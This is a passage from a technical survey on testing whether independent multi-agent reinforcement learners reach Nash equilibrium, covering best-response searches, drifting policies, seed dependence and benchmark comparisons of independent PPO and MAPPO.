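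If each episode ends in success or failure, running 3,200 episodes with each policy estimates the gain with a standard error of at most 0.0125, which is small enough to detect a gain of 0.05. Someone who tries several deviations should re-estimate the gain of the best one on new episodes, because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

### How much of the gap a search finds

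In small games, one can compare a learned deviation with the exact best response. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) did this for two-player zero-sum games, using a neural network combined with a search that knew the opponent's policy. In Leduc, a small version of poker, the method found 86% of the true gap against a random player and 93% against a trained one. In the bidding game Liar's Dice, it found 94% and 97%.

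The results were less even in a much larger poker game. Against a player who always calls, the learned method found only 69% of the gap, while an older search with a hand-written poker rule found 99%. Against a random player, the learned method found 99% and the older one 65%. Trying several kinds of deviator and keeping the best is therefore safer. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) includes scripted strategies among its candidates, and *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) uses two different exploiters and reports their gains as lower bounds.

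Matches between trained agents are a poor substitute for testing against a best response. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues' trained agent lost 0.72 per game to a much stronger agent, but 2.23 per game to learned best responses. *NashPG* (2025) uses matches only alongside a best-response test. In games too large to calculate the best response exactly, it trains a new exploiter at every checkpoint.

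Papers also summarize the gains differently. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages them over the players, and notes that with $n$ players the largest gain can be $n$ times the average. In a population of 1,000, one agent could gain 10 even when the average gain is 0.01.

### The channel example under test

Suppose the channel agents' buffers are always full. The table shows what the tests would find in four situations, assuming the search succeeds.

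| Joint policy | Average total reward | Largest gain | After a small change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 3 send | 2 | 0 | Learners return |
| Only agent 2 sends | 1 | 0 | Learners return |
| Agent 2 sends with probability 5/6, agents 1 and 3 with 5/12 each | 0 | 0 | Learners move away |
| All send, then all wait | −0.9 | 1.4 or 1 | The cycle resumes |

The learners take small gradient steps in the first three rows and switch completely to their best replies in the last. In that last row, the gain depends on when the tester freezes the policies. If everyone is sending, agent 2 gains 1.4 by waiting, and if everyone is waiting, any agent gains 1 by sending. Freezing an average of the two policies, with each agent sending half the time, would hide much of the problem, because the agents never play that average and the largest gain from it would be only 0.2.

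The best-response test can't distinguish the first three rows, since all of them are equilibria. Only changing the policies reveals that the third is unstable. A larger change also shows which of the two stable equilibria is more robust. If every sending probability moves by 0.2 towards the opposite action, the learners return to the equilibrium they started from. If it moves by 0.4, they end up at the better equilibrium regardless of which of the two they started from.

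A longer memory makes no difference in any row, because the frozen policies don't react to anything and the buffers never change.

### Oscillating rewards

When rewards swing, the agents are often making large changes at the same time. A simple check is to reduce the step size or let one agent update at a time. If the swings stop and the best-response gain falls, the updates were too large. If the swings continue with very small steps, the cause may be a conflict of interest, as in matching pennies.

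The size of updates also mattered when Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested independent learning in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* They trained teams of combat units with independent proximal policy optimization (independent PPO), which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% in one update. Without this limit, the teams performed poorly on all six maps tested. Lowering the learning rate instead didn't bring the same benefit. The researchers suggest that the limit suppresses occasional disastrous updates. They measured win rates and didn't test for equilibrium.

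### Steady rewards with drifting policies

In a penalty-kick game studied by Barfuss and Mann, one agent is the keeper and the other the kicker. Each picks left or right, and the keeper wins the point if they match. Only agent 1's actions determine the roles, which swap whenever it plays left as keeper or right as kicker. If both agents see their roles, the idealized learners cycle or behave chaotically. If neither can tell the roles apart, their rewards quickly settle at zero, but the policies continue to drift. Agent 1 plays left half the time, while agent 2's probability of playing left moves slowly towards ½ and has not reached it after 1,000 updates.

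Suppose agent 2 currently plays left 75% of the time, and each agent gains 1 for a point won and loses 1 for a point lost. If agent 1 has no memory and plays left with probability $p$, it earns $-\tfrac12(2p-1)^2$ per step on average. Its best choice is therefore $p=\tfrac12$, and agent 2 then earns zero whatever it does. A test that tries only memoryless deviations would find no gain.

A deviator that remembers its last action does much better. If agent 1 alternates between left and right, then after at most one mistake it always plays left as keeper and right as kicker. It wins 75% of the points and earns 0.5 per step. A gain that appears only when the deviator has more memory indicates aliasing, which the reward curve does not show here.

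Comparing the action probabilities of two saved policies on the same set of histories can reveal drift. The size of a single update is less informative. Barfuss and Mann count a run as converged when an update changes the policy by less than $10^{-5}$, but 10,000 updates of that size in the same direction add up to a change of 0.1. They didn't run best-response tests.

### Outcomes that depend on the seed

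When a game has several equilibria, different random seeds can lead to different ones. In the earlier calculation with random inertia, 31% of runs ended with only agent 2 sending. Three seeds would miss that outcome 33% of the time, and ten seeds would miss it 2% of the time. Averaging the runs would give a total reward of about 1.69, which doesn't occur in any single run. A report should therefore show the results for each seed separately.

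Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained agents that passed on part of their rewards to the others. In one seven-player game, agents that kept 46% of their own rewards earned a total of 208 on average over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 231. Those that kept 29% earned 540, with a standard deviation of 45. The first group's standard deviation was larger than its mean, which suggests that its runs ended with very different outcomes.

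Noise in the observations can change which outcomes are stable. In another of Barfuss and Mann's games, two agents face either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, with equal probability. In the stag hunt, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, an agent does better by cooperating if the other cooperates. Each agent gets a noisy reading of which game it is in. At each noise level, they started the learners from 100 random joint policies.

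- **Accurate readings.** The agents always defect in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt they either both cooperate or both defect, depending on where they started.
- **Some noise for both.** The average reward falls, because agents defect when they mistake a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma.
- **A lot of noise for both.** Cooperating whatever the reading says becomes stable and earns each agent 5 on average. Always defecting, which earns 0, is stable too.
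- **A lot of noise for one.** The agent with poor readings always cooperates. The other defects in the prisoner's dilemma and earns more than 5.

Learning also became much slower near the noise levels where the outcome changed, so a run that stops early there could look settled when it isn't. Barfuss and Mann match the stable outcomes to equilibria known from theory, which is stronger evidence than rewards alone, but they judged the runs only by whether policies stopped changing.

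### Collapse as agents are added

A system that works with a few agents may fail with more, for at least two reasons. The agents may no longer be able to learn a good joint policy, or the good joint policy may no longer be in each agent's interest.

Willis and colleagues found a collapse that fits the second explanation. Their agents harvested apples that grow back only if some are left on the patch. Each agent had its own network and trained with PPO. The researchers added players one at a time, with 9,000 episodes at each stage. With two to four players, the agents kept the apples growing across all five random seeds. With five to seven, they soon ate everything and the total reward collapsed. Each agent gets the whole benefit of an extra apple, but its share of the future loss shrinks as the group grows. Willis and colleagues call the collapsed outcomes equilibria, but they measured total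 reward and did not run a best-response test, which would show whether a single agent could still gain by harvesting less.

*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) studies a case without such a dilemma. Agents using Q-learning had to reach the same goal on a grid, in 19 combinations of grid size and crowding with 50 seeds each. Sixteen agents on a 16×16 grid learned smoothly. Eighteen agents on a 24×24 grid repeatedly learned to arrive together and then lost the ability. In crowded grids, success fell to almost zero.

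Part of this fall comes from counting an episode as a success only if every agent arrives. If each agent independently arrived 95% of the time, 16 agents would all arrive in 44% of episodes and 128 agents in 0.1%. The agents also shared one network and pooled their data, so they weren't fully independent learners.

Yamaguchi proposes using the variance of the learners' prediction errors as a warning sign, which an agent can monitor without seeing the others. But low variance doesn't guarantee success, because some of the groups that failed had settled early on poor policies, and their errors had levelled off too. The study measured success and stability but did not test for equilibrium.

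### What the benchmark studies measured

Most evidence on independent PPO is about reward in team tasks. Researchers usually compare it with multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), whose value estimates may use the full state during training. The table gives results for three of the hard StarCraft maps from Schroeder de Witt and colleagues and for a task from *CoRe-MARL* (2026) in which agents redistribute resources across a network.

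| Task | Measure | Independent PPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, corridor | Median win rate | 80% | 0% |
| StarCraft, 6 against 8 | Median win rate | 60% | 9% |
| StarCraft, 8 against 9 | Median win rate | 90% | 80% |
| Resource redistribution | Reward, last 100 of 30,000 episodes | −17.81 | −5.68 |

Results on *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator, were also mixed, with independent PPO ahead in three scenarios. Extra information during training can evidently help or hurt, depending on the task. The StarCraft agents shared network weights, so they weren't fully independent learners either. None of these comparisons included a best-response test.

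High rewards may also be weak evidence of how agents handle hidden information. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained independent PPO and MAPPO on 37 team scenarios, with and without memory, and compared runs that used the same seed. Memory was necessary for high rewards in only 43% of scenarios. Yet all the trained policies made some use of the past, so a policy that depends on its history doesn't necessarily need that history to earn high rewards.

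Their comparison differs from the memory step in the best-response test. They gave memory to the whole team and retrained every agent, which shows whether memory helps on the task. The test gives memory to one agent and freezes the rest, which shows whether an agent with memory could gain by deviating from a particular joint policy.

For teams with a shared reward, the Nash gap is at most the difference between the best central controller's reward and the team's, because no agent can raise the reward above what that controller would earn. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, measured this difference for agents that inspect and repair a four-component system, kept small enough to compute a near-optimal central solution.

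When the system needed all four components, decentralized methods fell short by 0.3% on average, so a deviating agent could gain almost nothing. When one working component was enough, the average shortfall was 10.3%, and the best method's was 6.3%. These larger shortfalls could be due to a poor equilibrium, unfinished learning or the lack of shared information. The study didn't test which. Some of its decentralized methods also used central training.

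### Retraining one agent in a large population

Seier and colleagues ran a best-response test in their June 2026 study of opinion dynamics with up to 1,000 agents. Each agent repeatedly guesses a hidden binary truth or abstains. Its reward for a guess is a weighted sum of two terms. The first, with weight $\alpha$, is 0.1 if the guess is correct and −0.2 if it is wrong. The second, with weight $1-\alpha$, is an average over its neighbours of 0.1 for agreeing with a neighbour's guess and −0.2 for disagreeing. Abstaining earns nothing.

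Seier and colleagues trained agents with independent PPO until their policies looked stable. They then picked three agents at random and retrained each one separately with a new network, keeping the rest of the population frozen. The retrained agents' average reward rose by up to 20%, with the largest gains when rewards depended mostly on the truth. The population had therefore not reached a Nash equilibrium.

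Three agents were enough to show this, but they wouldn't have been enough to support the opposite conclusion. If 10% of agents could gain by deviating, three random picks would miss all of them 73% of the time. It takes 29 picks to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Some of the 20% gain may also come from the retrained agent having a network to itself, and not from unfinished learning, since the population shared one network with a label to tell the agents apart.

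The study used ten seeds, and for several values of $\alpha$ one of them ended with everyone abstaining. Seier and colleagues left that seed out and analysed the other nine. But a guess counts as disagreement if the neighbours abstain, so an agent that guesses alone earns at most

$$0.1\,\alpha-0.2\,(1-\alpha),$$

even if it knows the truth. This is negative whenever $\alpha$ is below ⅔. If the others abstain whatever they see, no agent can then gain by guessing, so for those values of $\alpha$ the discarded outcome is an exact Nash equilibrium.
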